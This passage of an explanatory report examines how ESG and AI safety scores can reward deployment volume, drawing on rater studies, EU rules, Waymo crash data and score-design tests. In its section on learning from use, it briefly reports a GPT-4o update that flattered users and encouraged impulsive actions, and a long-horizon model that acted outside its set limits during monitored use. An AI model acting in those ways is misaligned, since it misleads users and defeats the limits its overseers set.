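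### Why raters disagree

*Aggregate Confusion*, a 2019 working paper by Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, compared ESG ratings from five prominent agencies and found an average correlation of only 0.61, according to MIT Sloan. The paper sorted the agencies' indicators into a common set of categories and traced the disagreement to three causes. A 2020 version covers six agencies, including MSCI and Sustainalytics.

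| Cause | Share of the disagreement | How it might arise with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | 56% | One rater judges AI safety by policies, another by incidents |
| Scope | 38% | One rater includes AI safety, another leaves it out |
| Weights | 6% | Both include it, but one gives it 2% of the score and the other 10% |

(The AI examples are hypothetical.)

Most of the disagreement therefore comes from raters using different indicators to measure what is supposed to be the same thing. Differences in weights explain only a small share of it, though weights may still have a large effect on a company's score. If every rater gave policies the same excessive weight, for example, the weights would cause no disagreement, but all the raters would still be rewarding companies for paperwork.

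Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect", in which an agency's overall view of a company influences its assessment of specific categories. An analyst who admires a company might judge an ambiguous AI policy generously. This makes the categories less independent than they look, so good scores on ten topics may be much weaker evidence in a company's favour than ten independent scores would be.

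Berg (2025), in *Aggregate Confusion*, expects the disagreement to persist because ESG ratings have no single measurable outcome, whereas credit raters can eventually check whether borrowers repaid their loans. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) nevertheless oppose standardising ESG ratings, because this would entrench an imperfect measure, make it easier for companies to manipulate and discourage research into better ones. They argue that the scores contain useful information, especially about stock returns.

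An investor could average several ratings, but that reduces only the errors that differ between raters. If all the raters favour companies that publish more, the average will have the same bias.

### What raters ask about AI

S&P Global's assessment for 2024 included two voluntary questions on AI, one about policies and one about using AI to measure or improve sustainability. Hüsing and Almtoft analysed the answers in *AI adoption is soaring but few companies are measuring its impact*. Of the 1,249 companies that answered the first question, 36% had an AI policy, either on its own or as part of another policy. Of the 1,578 that answered the second, 29% used AI for sustainability, and only 21% of those users, or roughly 100 companies, quantified its impact. The full assessment covered about 13,000 companies.

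Among large companies, 49% used AI for sustainability, compared with 26% of small ones. If S&P Global had given points for this use, large companies would have had another advantage. Some of the uses could well prevent harm. In the materials sector, for example, 51% of companies used AI to improve health and safety at work. But a company could use such a system without having fewer accidents, so the number of accidents would be a better indicator.

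For 2026, S&P Global introduced a criterion on responsible AI with two questions for all industries. The policy question lists nine topics, including privacy, bias, human control of critical decisions and a commitment not to use systems for purposes such as social scoring. It also covers whether the board or executives have endorsed the policy. The second question lists nine parts of an AI programme:

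- limits on access to sensitive capabilities
- labels on AI-generated content
- checks for models that get worse over time
- regular tests of deployed models for bias
- efforts to reduce the environmental footprint
- an appeals process for people affected by AI decisions
- measurement of AI's effect on sustainability
- staff training
- external verification of the AI management system

A company could write the policy before using any AI, but about five of the nine parts of the programme, such as testing deployed models for bias, require a system in use. As in the AI Safety Index, though, a company gets no extra points for having more users.

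Companies can mark either question as not applicable only if public evidence shows that they use no AI, including AI from other suppliers. S&P Global generally redistributes the weight of questions marked not applicable, so a company that can prove it has no AI needn't lose points. But a company that cancelled a dangerous AI product and kept an AI tool for writing emails wouldn't qualify. It would need the same kinds of safeguards as other companies that use AI and would get no specific credit for the cancellation.

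Neither question measures harm. A company gets credit for testing its models for bias, whether or not the tests find any, and for having an appeals process, even if most appeals succeed because the system is unreliable. S&P Global's question on information security does cover whether a company discloses its number of breaches, but there is no equivalent for AI incidents. S&P Global separately monitors news of controversies, so a widely reported AI failure could still affect a company's score.

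S&P Global also considered a question that was much closer to rewarding adoption. According to Anthesis, it would have covered companies' investment in AI and the resulting revenue, savings and return, with extra credit for publishing the figures. The proposal was for all industries, but the question isn't in the 2026 handbook for software companies. Credit seems to have depended on tracking and publishing the figures rather than on how high they were, but a company with little AI would have had less to report.

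Other groups also focus on governance. Just Intelligence's *Responsible AI Data Points* proposes nine data points for its 2027 rankings of large US companies, all based on public disclosures. Most concern policies, oversight, training and investment in communities. One covers the effects of AI adoption on a company's workforce, which could include a real harm if it records layoffs. ISS-Corporate's *Artificial Intelligence and Governance* examines board oversight of AI and the disclosure of policies. The Thomson Reuters Foundation's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026) describes a voluntary disclosure scheme that covers both how companies adopt AI and how they govern it. The foundation warns that adoption is outpacing governance, so it doesn't treat wider use as a sign of responsibility.

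| | What it covers | Points for wider AI use | Measure of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P Global, policy | Published commitments | No | No |
| S&P Global, programme | Safeguards and training | No, but some parts require AI in use | No |
| S&P Global, proposed financial question | AI investment, revenue, savings and returns | Indirectly | No |
| Just Intelligence, proposed | Policies, oversight, training and effects on workers | No | Possibly, for workers |

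None of the raters in the table adds an AI adoption rate to a safety or governance score. Other ESG raters might, since MSCI, Sustainalytics and others have their own methods. The more immediate problem with the raters in the table is that a company can improve its AI score by publishing documents.

### What raters must now disclose in the EU

The EU's regulation has applied since July 2, 2026. It requires raters that operate in the EU to publish an overview of their methods, the topics they cover, the limitations of their data and any use of AI in rating. They must also state whether a rating assesses risks to the company, the company's impacts or both, and in what proportion. This should make it harder to present a rating of financial risk as evidence that a company does little harm.

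Raters should provide separate environmental, social and governance ratings, but the regulation allows a single combined rating if the rater publishes the weight of each category. The rater must also give paying users and rated companies the result for each category, so they can see whether a high environmental score made up for a poor social one. They are also entitled to more detail about the indicators and weighting method. If a rating changes because of a material change in method or data sources, the rater has to explain this to them, which helps them distinguish real improvements from changes in how the rating was produced.

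Separate ratings don't prevent strong scores from offsetting weak ones within a category. S&P Global puts responsible AI under its governance and economic dimension, alongside tax strategy, business ethics and board structure. A company could therefore offset weak AI safeguards with a more independent board, and a separate governance rating wouldn't reveal it. The regulation requires raters to publish the weights of the three main categories, but not the weight of each topic within them. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/871* (2026), which specifies the disclosures in more detail, doesn't require this either. S&P Global says it already publishes its weights for individual criteria.

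The rules on weights address the smallest of the three causes of disagreement that Berg and colleagues identified. The requirements to disclose topics and indicators are probably more useful, because they help investors see differences in scope and measurement. But disclosure won't make the indicators better. The regulation bars EU authorities from interfering with the content of ratings or methods, so a rater could base half of its governance score on AI adoption if it disclosed its method properly.

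The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) supervises ESG raters. Those already operating in the EU had until November 2 to apply for authorisation or recognition, or to register if they were small. The *Public Statement on Publication or distribution of ESG ratings by third parties* (ESMA, 2026) advises anyone who republishes ratings to check ESMA's public register after that date. A rater may appear there while its application is pending, so a listed rater isn't necessarily authorised. Authorisation also doesn't mean that a rater's ratings are accurate.

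The regulation also exempts non-profits and individuals, such as academics and journalists, who publish free ratings for non-commercial purposes. Even if a free AI safety scorecard counted as an ESG rating, its builder would probably be exempt, though the regulation encourages non-profits to adopt the transparency requirements where they apply. The Commission must evaluate the regulation by January 2, 2029, including whether it has reduced the use of misleading ratings.

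## When more deployment does mean more safety

More deployment can prevent harm if the AI replaces something more dangerous, if its developer learns from its use, or if the AI is itself a safeguard. Any of these can justify giving some credit for deployment volume, but not for volume alone.

### Replacing a more dangerous alternative

Suppose an organisation has M tasks to do and AI does N of them. The AI causes r incidents per task, and people cause b, which is the baseline rate. If all incidents are equally severe,

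total harm = N × r + (M − N) × b

The hypothetical firm has 10 million tasks. It automated 2 million in Year 1, with 10 incidents per million, and 7 million in Year 2, with 15 incidents per million. Whether the added automation reduced harm depends on how many incidents people would have caused doing the same tasks.

| Incidents per million tasks done by people (b) | Total in Year 1 | Total in Year 2 | Change |
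|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 + 160 = 180 | 105 + 60 = 165 | −15 |
| 17 | 20 + 136 = 156 | 105 + 51 = 156 | 0 |
| 8 | 20 + 64 = 84 | 105 + 24 = 129 | +45 |

The firm's composite score rises from 56 to 70 in all three cases, because b isn't in its formula.

The break-even baseline is the number of incidents the AI added, divided by the number of tasks it took over:

b = (N₂r₂ − N₁r₁) / (N₂ − N₁) = (105 − 20) / (7 − 2) = 17 per million

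This is higher than the AI's Year 2 rate of 15 because the AI also got worse at the 2 million tasks it was already doing. If people caused 16 incidents per million tasks, the AI would still be slightly safer than people in Year 2, but total incidents would have risen from 148 to 153.

The calculation assumes that people would otherwise have done all 5 million newly automated tasks. If half of them were new work that nobody would have done, the break-even baseline would double to 34 per million. The baseline must also be measured on the tasks that the AI took over. People might average 20 incidents per million across all their work but only 12 on the easier tasks that the firm automated. The expansion would then have prevented 60 human incidents and added 85 from the AI.

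### Waymo's crash record

The best evidence of AI replacing something more dangerous comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference | Estimated crashes prevented |
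|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | 841 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | 357 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | 55 |

The figures include crashes that other drivers caused. Injury crashes involving pedestrians were 93% less frequent than the benchmark, and those involving cyclists were 86% less frequent.

Waymo builds the human benchmark from police crash records and estimates of the miles people drive. The benchmark includes only passenger vehicles, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo's own cars drive most. For injury crashes, it is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco but only 1.95 in Phoenix. If Waymo had used the Phoenix benchmark for San Francisco, its reduction in injury crashes there would have come out at about 66% instead of 90%.

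Waymo counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes when comparing itself with human drivers, because a collision between two human drivers involves two vehicles whose miles both count towards the total. In 2022, the US had 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles but only 1.9 crashes, so comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles with human crashes would make human drivers look much safer than they are.

People also fail to report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo adjusts the injury benchmark to account for them. Without this adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes those comparisons slightly unfavourable to its cars.

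### Independent checks and disputes

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, did its own analysis of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than for human drivers, very close to Waymo's own figure. The reduction was 68% for all crashes that people would typically report to the police.

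Companies must report some very minor crashes, so the researchers had to judge which ones people would have reported. They counted 64 for Waymo's driverless cars. If they had wrongly excluded another 64, the reduction would still have been about 36%. But the results varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's advantage in San Francisco is therefore much less certain for minor crashes than for injuries.

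Insurance claims provide a different kind of check. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. The study found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Compared with people driving recent cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer safety features explain little of the difference. Waymo worked on the study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, so the study isn't fully independent.

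One objection is that the human benchmark includes drunk and tired drivers. That is appropriate if Waymo replaces typical driving, but many of its passengers might otherwise have taken a taxi with a sober professional driver. Waymo says there are no public data good enough for a comparison with taxis. To be safer than Waymo, taxi drivers would need an injury crash rate per mile below 18% of the average driver's (0.67 / 3.77), which seems unlikely.

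It is also uncertain how much human driving Waymo replaces. In March, when its cars drove over 4 million miles a week, Waymo estimated that they prevented about one serious-injury crash every eight days. The estimate assumes that a person would otherwise have driven all of those miles. But Waymo's cars sometimes travel empty, and some passengers might otherwise have taken a train or stayed home. If only 30% of the 271.3 million miles replaced human driving, Waymo would have prevented about 125 injury crashes instead of 841.

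Waymo's service reduces the number of injury crashes as long as at least 18% of its miles replace average human driving, and it very probably meets that condition. Waymo argues that overall driving would have to increase by more than 80% before its service caused a net increase in crashes. That threshold is wrong, because even a small increase in driving adds crashes if it doesn't replace anything more dangerous.

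Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to test for a difference in fatal crashes alone. Its comparison excludes freeways, covers cities with little snow, and doesn't adjust for the time of day. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has already mapped. The results also combine many versions of the software, so they are weaker evidence about the newest one.

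### Why other AI systems can't borrow this result

Other driverless cars may be much more dangerous than Waymo's. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested an open-source system called Autoware.Universe in simulation and on a test track. It demonstrated 6 of 14 driving competencies and crashed about 3,000 times per million miles, roughly 1,000 times the average human rate. If it drove one of every thousand miles driven in a city and kept that crash rate, it would roughly double the city's crashes. An indicator that counted driverless miles would rise as much for each of those miles as for each of Waymo's.

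Outsiders can't calculate comparable crash rates for most of Waymo's competitors. IIHS identified 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles and 10 involving Zoox vehicles, but neither company had published its mileage.

The baseline is harder to measure for chatbots than for self-driving cars. Human driving has police reports, insurance claims and a standard unit of exposure, but nobody keeps comparable records of bad advice from friends, search engines or doctors. A chatbot conversation might replace any of these, or nothing at all, and it might be about a recipe or about whether to stop taking a medicine. A company could measure the baseline for a narrow use, such as questions people would otherwise ask a pharmacist, but that wouldn't justify credit for its chatbot's other conversations.

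### Learning from use

Deployment can also make later systems safer. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* makes this case for "iterative deployment", releasing gradually more capable systems and learning from each. OpenAI used to expect AI to jump suddenly from solving toy problems to changing the world, and it initially withheld its early language model GPT-2 out of caution. It now expects more continuous progress. If that's right, dealing with problems in today's systems is good preparation for dealing with problems in the next ones, and gradual releases give society time to adapt.

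The argument holds only if lessons from one system carry over to the next and each step is small enough that people can recover from its failures. OpenAI acknowledges that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

Deployment sometimes reveals problems that tests missed. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025. By April 27, early use had made the problem clear, and on April 28 OpenAI began restoring the previous version. OpenAI also learned from the episode how many people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

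OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's use at 500 million people a week at the time, but OpenAI could have caught this problem with far fewer users. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI had already discussed the risk of sycophancy but had no test for it before release. It also tried the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. A larger group might well have liked it too, since people often enjoy flattery, so OpenAI needed to test for sycophancy directly rather than add more users.

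A more recent case involved no public release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model designed to work alone for long periods acted outside the limits set for it during monitored use by staff. Existing tests had missed this behaviour. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's training and added a monitor that can interrupt its work. It then restored limited access. This is good evidence that developers can make a model safer by learning from its use, but OpenAI would have earned no credit for it under a score that counted customers.

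The people who bear the risk of this learning may not be the ones who benefit. Suppose a release causes 50 incidents, and fixing the faults it reveals lowers the incident rate from 10 to 8 per million tasks. After another 25 million tasks, the fix will have prevented 50 incidents, and after that there is a net gain. That doesn't help the people affected by the first 50, who may not have known they were taking part in a test.

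Some harms also can't be reversed. A company can withdraw a chatbot update in a day or two, but it can't recall a model that people have downloaded, or bring back someone who died after following bad advice. OpenAI accepts that the risks of a future model could outweigh its benefits, and says it might then test the model in a secure setting or limit it to trusted users. By September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). What developers learn from people using a model comes too late to replace that documentation.

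Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the company leaned towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, according to Fortune (2025). This is a serious concern because evidence about a new danger is usually weakest before anyone has been hurt. Still, requiring proof that a model is harmless would rule out almost every release. A reasonable standard would require stronger evidence of safety when the possible harm is larger or harder to reverse.

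Learning from deployment also has diminishing returns. By the same arithmetic as the 3/n rule, a fault that affects one use in 10,000 has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once in the first 30,000 uses. If the company doesn't notice or fix it, the next 100 million uses will produce about 10,000 more cases and reveal little new about it. A fault that affects one use in 100 million would take about 300 million uses to find with the same confidence. Each tenfold increase in use therefore reveals faults that are about ten times rarer, but it also produces ten times as many incidents from any fault that isn't fixed.

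Waymo's record is at least consistent with this. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier study of Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles, which found an 80% reduction in injury crashes. After 38 times as many miles, the reduction is 82%. Meanwhile, Waymo expanded into new areas and refined its benchmark, so its cars may have improved more than these figures show. But most of the benefit of the additional miles came from replacing human driving and from more precise estimates, not from a visibly lower crash rate.

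### Safeguards only work where people use them

A fraud detector or an emergency brake protects no one while it sits in a laboratory. For a safeguard, wider use can therefore be part of safety itself. The harm it prevents is roughly

harm prevented = existing harm × share covered × share of covered harm that it stops

Automatic emergency braking is a simple example. Waymo estimates that it reduces rear-end crashes, which make up about a quarter of all crashes, by about 50%. If 40% of cars had it and drove as much as the others, it would prevent about 5% of all crashes (0.4 × 0.25 × 0.5). If every car had it, it would prevent about 12.5%. An indicator that gave points for fitting more cars with it would mostly reward a real safety gain.

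The formula works here because the danger already existed, someone has measured how much the safeguard reduces it, and better brakes probably don't make people drive much more. But it leaves out any harm the safeguard causes, such as false alarms or carelessness. IIHS warns that partial automation, which steers and brakes while a person supervises, can make drivers less attentive and too trusting of the system. Calling such a system a driver's aid doesn't show that it prevents crashes.

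A safeguard also deserves less credit when it protects people from a risk that its owner created. Suppose a company launches AI agents that would cause 100 incidents a year, along with a monitor that prevents 90 of them. The monitor is valuable, but there are 10 more incidents a year than if the company had launched neither. If an indicator counted monitored tasks, the company's score would rise as it launched more agents, even though the number of remaining incidents would rise too.

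### Conditions for giving credit

Deployment can earn safety credit if there is a measured baseline for the work that the AI replaced. The credit should reflect the harm prevented, N × (b − r), rather than the deployment volume N, where b is the baseline incident rate and r is the AI's incident rate. With a baseline of 20 incidents per million, the invented firm prevented 20 incidents in Year 1 and 35 in Year 2. With a baseline of 8 per million, its AI added 4 incidents in Year 1 and 49 in Year 2, so it deserves no credit. As with avoided emissions, someone has to justify the assumption about what would have happened otherwise.

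The AI's own incident rate is also uncertain. By the 3/n rule, the AI would have to complete 150,000 tasks without an incident before the upper limit on its rate fell to a baseline of 20 per million, and more to show a clear improvement.

The comparison should also use the same kinds of tasks and places for the AI and the baseline, count incidents the same way for both, and adjust for differences in reporting. Results from city streets shouldn't count as evidence of safety on freeways, and a major change to the model requires new evidence.

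A safety indicator also has to account for severity, because an AI that causes fewer incidents than people can still do more damage. Waymo's cars avoid an even larger share of serious injuries than of minor ones, so an indicator that weighted all incidents equally would understate their benefit.

Finally, deployment should not create a large new risk that the comparison leaves out. *The AI Safety Paradox* (Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 333 sources and found that measurable safety improvements often come with new harms, which may take longer to appear or affect different people. For example, a camera system could make a factory safer but harm the poorly paid workers who label its training data. Leaving out such different harms because they are hard to add together gives them a weight of zero.

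A failure that affects every copy of a system at once is particularly easy to miss. Suppose a fleet of driverless cars prevents 100 injuries a year, but each year has a 1% chance of a faulty update that injures 20,000 people. Faulty updates would cause an average of 200 injuries a year, twice as many as the fleet prevents. The fleet would also have about a 95% chance of going five years without such a failure, so an excellent crash record over that time would be weak evidence that the danger is low. Credit for deployment should therefore also depend on evidence that the operator can limit such failures, for example by releasing updates to a few cars first and testing that it can quickly reverse them.

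## How to build a score that volume alone cannot raise

A different score design can prevent most of the problems described so far. The procedure below roughly follows the order of the OECD handbook, which starts with a definition and covers weights and robustness checks later. Steps 2, 4 and 7 are additions for AI, whose use can grow severalfold in a year.

1. State what the score measures.
2. Move adoption to a separate context panel.
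3. Report the incident rate, total harm and severity together, with their uncertainty.
4. Set a limit on the incident rate that tightens as exposure grows.
5. Choose how to combine the indicators.
6. Mark missing data as missing.
7. Give credit for justified decisions not to deploy.
8. Test the score before publishing it.

### From the definition to the limit

A score should define what it measures specifically enough to settle which indicators belong. A score for "responsible AI" could include almost any indicator, such as the number of staff with a chatbot licence. That number would not belong in a score for "harm that the firm's AI systems caused this year", because issuing more licences doesn't reduce harm.

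Readers still need adoption figures to interpret the results, so the builder can show the automation rate, number of tasks and revenue in a context panel that has no weight in the score. Counts of safety activities can also rise with size, because large organisations do more of everything. Mushkani puts counts, such as the number of public consultations, on a logarithmic scale, so that each extra one adds less than the last. If the top of the scale were 50 consultations, a company that went from five to ten would still raise its score on that measure from 0.46 to 0.61. A share, such as the proportion of AI systems that an outsider has audited, does not rise just because a company does more of everything.

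The safety results should include both the incident rate and the total number of incidents, because either can improve while the other gets worse. The simplest way to account for severity is to count serious incidents separately, so that nobody has to decide how many wrong invoices are as bad as one injury.

The limit on the incident rate then follows from the total that people are willing to tolerate:

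highest acceptable rate = tolerable incidents per year / tasks per year

If 20 incidents a year are tolerable, a firm that runs 2 million tasks a year can have 10 incidents per million tasks, and a firm that runs 7 million can have just under 2.9. Choosing a fixed number of incidents is a value judgement, and so is choosing a fixed rate. A fixed limit of 10 per million allows the first firm 20 incidents and the second 70, usually without anyone having decided that 70 is acceptable.

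### Choosing how to combine the results

Suppose the hypothetical rating agency drops automation from its score and adds an indicator of total harm. On the new indicator, a firm gets 100 points for up to 20 incidents a year. Above that, its points are 2,000 divided by its number of incidents that year. The agency keeps its old incident-rate indicator, which falls from 100 points at zero incidents to 0 points at 50 incidents per million.

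The table shows the results of five ways of combining these indicators for the firm from the two-year example. The last column shows an alternative Year 2, in which the firm also expands to 7 million tasks but halves its incident rate.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Alternative Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents per million tasks | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| Total incidents | 20 | 105 | 35 |
| Rate indicator | 80 | 70 | 90 |
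| Total harm indicator | 100 | 19 | 57 |
| Simple average | 90 | 45 | 74 |
| Geometric mean | 89 | 37 | 72 |
| Minimum | 80 | 19 | 57 |
| Rate indicator with a gate at 20 incidents | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Rate indicator with a 10% penalty above 20 incidents | 80 | 63 | 81 |

All five scores drop from Year 1 to Year 2, whereas the agency's original score rose from 56 to 70. Removing adoption mattered more than the choice of formula. Even the geometric mean, which made things worse when automation was one of the indicators, now works reasonably well because both indicators measure harm.

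In the alternative Year 2, the score rises slightly even though total incidents went from 20 to 35, because halving the incident rate raises the score by more than the 10% penalty lowers it. A penalty of more than 11% would make the score fall. But if people would have caused more incidents on the same tasks, the firm arguably deserves a higher score, and only a measured baseline can show whether they would have.

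A gate suits harms that no other achievement should make up for. A penalty is better for harms that are serious but hard to document, because a wrongly accused organisation then loses only some of its points. An average is the easiest to explain and the least affected by a single bad measurement, but it also does the most to let good results in one area make up for harms in another.

### Missing data and decisions not to deploy

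Organisations may leave the same data blank for different reasons. One may refuse to disclose its incidents, while another may have no AI and therefore no incident rate, since zero incidents divided by zero tasks is undefined. The builder should mark the first as "not disclosed" and the second as "not applicable".

When some data is undisclosed, a range is more informative than a single score. In Mushkani's pilot, OpenAI had the highest score, 0.32 out of 1, but public evidence existed for only about 40% of the indicators. If coverage was the same in all four parts of the index, scoring the missing indicators as zero would give about 0.13, and scoring them as perfect about 0.73. Mushkani suggests that buyers set minimums for the overall score, for each part and for coverage. A builder who instead gives every blank the lowest mark should call that mark a penalty for secrecy, given the ruling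 against Leapfrog.

Mushkani's index also doesn't deduct points for incidents that a company discloses, and it counts a detailed account of what went wrong as evidence of accountability. This removes a reason to hide incidents, and it works for an index of governance. A score for safety outcomes has to count incidents, but it can separately give credit for how thoroughly a company looks for them.

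A score can credit decisions not to deploy by measuring the share of release decisions in which the organisation set its safety standard beforehand, published the test results and then followed the standard. The bank that cancelled its unfair loan system could then earn full marks. Because the indicator is a share, fifty good decisions earn no more than one does. An organisation that made no release decisions would be marked "not applicable".

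### The two-year example with a new report

Suppose that 2 of the firm's 20 incidents in Year 1 were serious, and 7 of the 105 in Year 2. The agency could replace its single score with this report:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents per million tasks (95% range) | 10 (6–15) | 15 (12–18) |
| Total incidents | 20 | 105 |
| Serious incidents | 2 | 7 |
| Limit on incidents per million tasks | 10 | 2.9 |
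| Result | At the limit | Over five times the limit |
| Incidents if people had done the same tasks | Not measured | Not measured |
| Context: automation rate | 20% | 70% |
| Context: automated tasks | 2 million | 7 million |

The Year 1 result is less certain than it looks, because the range extends well above the limit. The agency would have needed to see 11 or fewer incidents to be confident that the rate was within the limit. In Year 2, even the low end of the range is four times the limit, so chance can't explain the failure.

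The rate of serious incidents was 1 per million in both years, though there were too few incidents to show a trend. The number of people who suffered one still more than tripled.

If the firm later measured how many incidents people cause on these tasks, and the comparison met the conditions for deployment credit, the agency could add how many incidents the firm's AI prevented or caused. Until then, readers can see from the blank baseline what they would need to know before calling the expansion safe or unsafe.

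If the agency needs one number, it could publish the lower of the two indicators, which falls from 80 to 19. The competitor that automated 20% of its tasks without an incident would score 100. Under the old formula it got 68 and ranked below the firm with 105 incidents.

### Tests that anyone can run

Outsiders can run most of these tests with only the formula and some invented data.

To test whether volume alone can raise a score, an evaluator can double the tasks and the incidents, keep everything else fixed, and recalculate the score. The Year 1 firm's score would rise from 56 to 64 under the agency's original formula, but fall from 80 to 50 under the minimum of the two new indicators. A safety score should never rise in this test unless its formula explicitly includes credit for the stronger evidence that a longer record provides.

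The redesigned score still fails if the firm adds 2 million trivial tasks and no incidents, because the average rate halves to 5 per million and the score rises from 80 to 90. To fix this, the agency has to calculate a separate rate for each kind of task or hold the mix of tasks constant.

One way to test a score is to apply it to an organisation that deploys nothing. Under the original formula, that organisation could get at most 60 points, all for having no incidents, while the firm with 105 incidents got 70. A safety score shouldn't rank an organisation lower just because it has no AI to cause incidents.

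A builder can test the score by dropping each indicator in turn. The agency's score rises from 56 to 70 with automation included, but falls from 80 to 70 without it. If dropping one indicator reverses the result, the builder should be able to explain why that indicator belongs in the score.

**Varying the weights at random** shows how much a ranking depends on the builder's choices, but it can also be falsely reassuring. The agency's score rises between the two years whenever automation has more than a sixth of the weight. If that weight were drawn at random between 0 and 100%, the score would rise in 83% of draws. The result holds across most weights, but it's still wrong because the score shouldn't include automation at all.

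A high correlation between the original scores and the reweighted ones isn't enough either. Ravallion compared the index that the World Bank used to allocate cheap loans with an equally weighted version and found a correlation of 0.96. But the Bank's weights changed the allocations by at least 20% for 31 of the 77 countries, because the allocations were so sensitive to the index. The builder should therefore report the largest changes as well as the correlation.

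**Correlating the scores with users or revenue** helps test whether size affects them. A strong correlation suggests that it does, although large organisations may really be safer. The test needs a reasonable number of organisations, because with only nine, as in the AI Safety Index, even a correlation of 0.6 could easily be due to chance.

**One test is to look for the benefit where nobody uses the technology.** This requires real data, and IIHS (2024) used it to study partial automation (supervised steering and braking). Nissan Rogues with this feature had 62% fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues with no crash avoidance features. Rogues with automatic braking and adaptive cruise control but no automated steering had 54% fewer. The apparent gain from adding steering was just as large on slower roads, where drivers have little reason to switch on partial automation, which suggests that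 the steering didn't cause it. The cars with partial automation were also more likely to have good headlights, and the differences in crash rates were greatest in the dark.

### The Global Index on Responsible AI

The 2026 edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI passes the basic volume test. It covers 135 countries, and none of its 38 indicators gives points for how much AI people or governments use. Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible AI*, give the formula:

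score = (0.6 × AI policy + 0.1 × civil society engagement + 0.3 × enabling conditions) × penalty

The penalty for government use of unacceptable-risk AI covers seven categories, including social scoring, biometric surveillance and discriminatory public services. One documented case multiplies a country's score by 0.96, two by 0.93, three by 0.91, and four or more by 0.90. The researchers found at least one case in 35 countries.

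Applying the penalty at the end makes it easy to see, and no existing strength exempts a country from it. But a country can still offset the penalty without withdrawing any of the systems. For example, a 10% penalty would lower a score of 60 to 54, and gaining about 11 points on AI policy would bring it back to 60.

The penalty also hardly increases with volume. The first case adds 4% to the penalty, the fourth adds 1%, and further cases add nothing. The index counts at most one case per category, so a government that already has one biometric surveillance system could add another, or extend the first from one city to the whole country, without losing more points. The evidence comes from public reports, which Adeleke and colleagues acknowledge may be scarce where civil society is weak or information is restricted. A secretive government could therefore avoid the penalty more easily than an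 open one.

Before the index was published, a statistical "pre-audit" recalculated its rankings in 47 ways. The variations included seven methods of normalisation, equal and random weights, geometric means, and methods that use only countries' ranks. Among the versions closest to the original method, about two thirds of countries moved by ten places or fewer. Norway came first in all the versions used for the published ranges, but South Africa, which ranked 77th in the index, ranged from 48th to 79th.

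Geometric means changed the rankings most, largely because many countries have zeros on some indicators. The published ranges exclude the rankings based on geometric means and each country's highest and lowest rank, so they understate how much the ranking depends on the method. Dropping single indicators made little difference. Dropping the most influential one, the share of electricity from low-carbon sources, shifted countries by a combined 34 places across the whole ranking.

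Adeleke and colleagues call the pre-audit independent. In the index's main report, they thank Daniela Benavente for its statistical review, and she also co-wrote the methodology. If she carried out the pre-audit, it wasn't fully independent. The methodology is detailed enough and the data public enough for someone else to repeat the work.

The bigger limitation is that, according to its methodology, the index does not measure whether policies work or how AI affects people. On each policy indicator, a country can get 16 of the 22 points for its laws and strategies, and the other 6 for initiatives such as programmes and institutions. The main report found evidence of implementation in only 55% of the cases where a country had an active policy. The global average of about 35 out of 100 therefore measures how far governments have got with rules and institutions, not harm.

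### How IIHS rates safeguards on partly automated cars

IIHS rates the safeguards around partial automation but gives no credit for the automation itself, because its crash research found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. Its president called the technology a convenience feature, like heated seats.

A system starts with zero demerits and collects them in seven categories, which IIHS's *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation* (2024) sets out:

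| Category | Main requirements for a good rating | Demerits if acceptable / marginal / poor |
|---|---|---|
| Driver monitoring | Detects when the driver's eyes, head or hands aren't ready for driving | 5 / 15 / 30 |
| Attention reminders | Gives two kinds of alert within 10 seconds, then a third kind or a slowdown within 20 | 5 / 15 / 30 |
| Emergency procedures | Slows the car, calls for help and stops the driver from restarting the automation | 5 / 15 / 30 |
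| Lane changes | Changes lanes only if the driver starts or confirms it | Poor only: 5 |
| Resuming after a stop | Stays stopped after a long wait or if the driver is looking away | 1 / 3 / 5 |
| Cooperative steering | Keeps helping while the driver steers | 3 / 6 / 10 |
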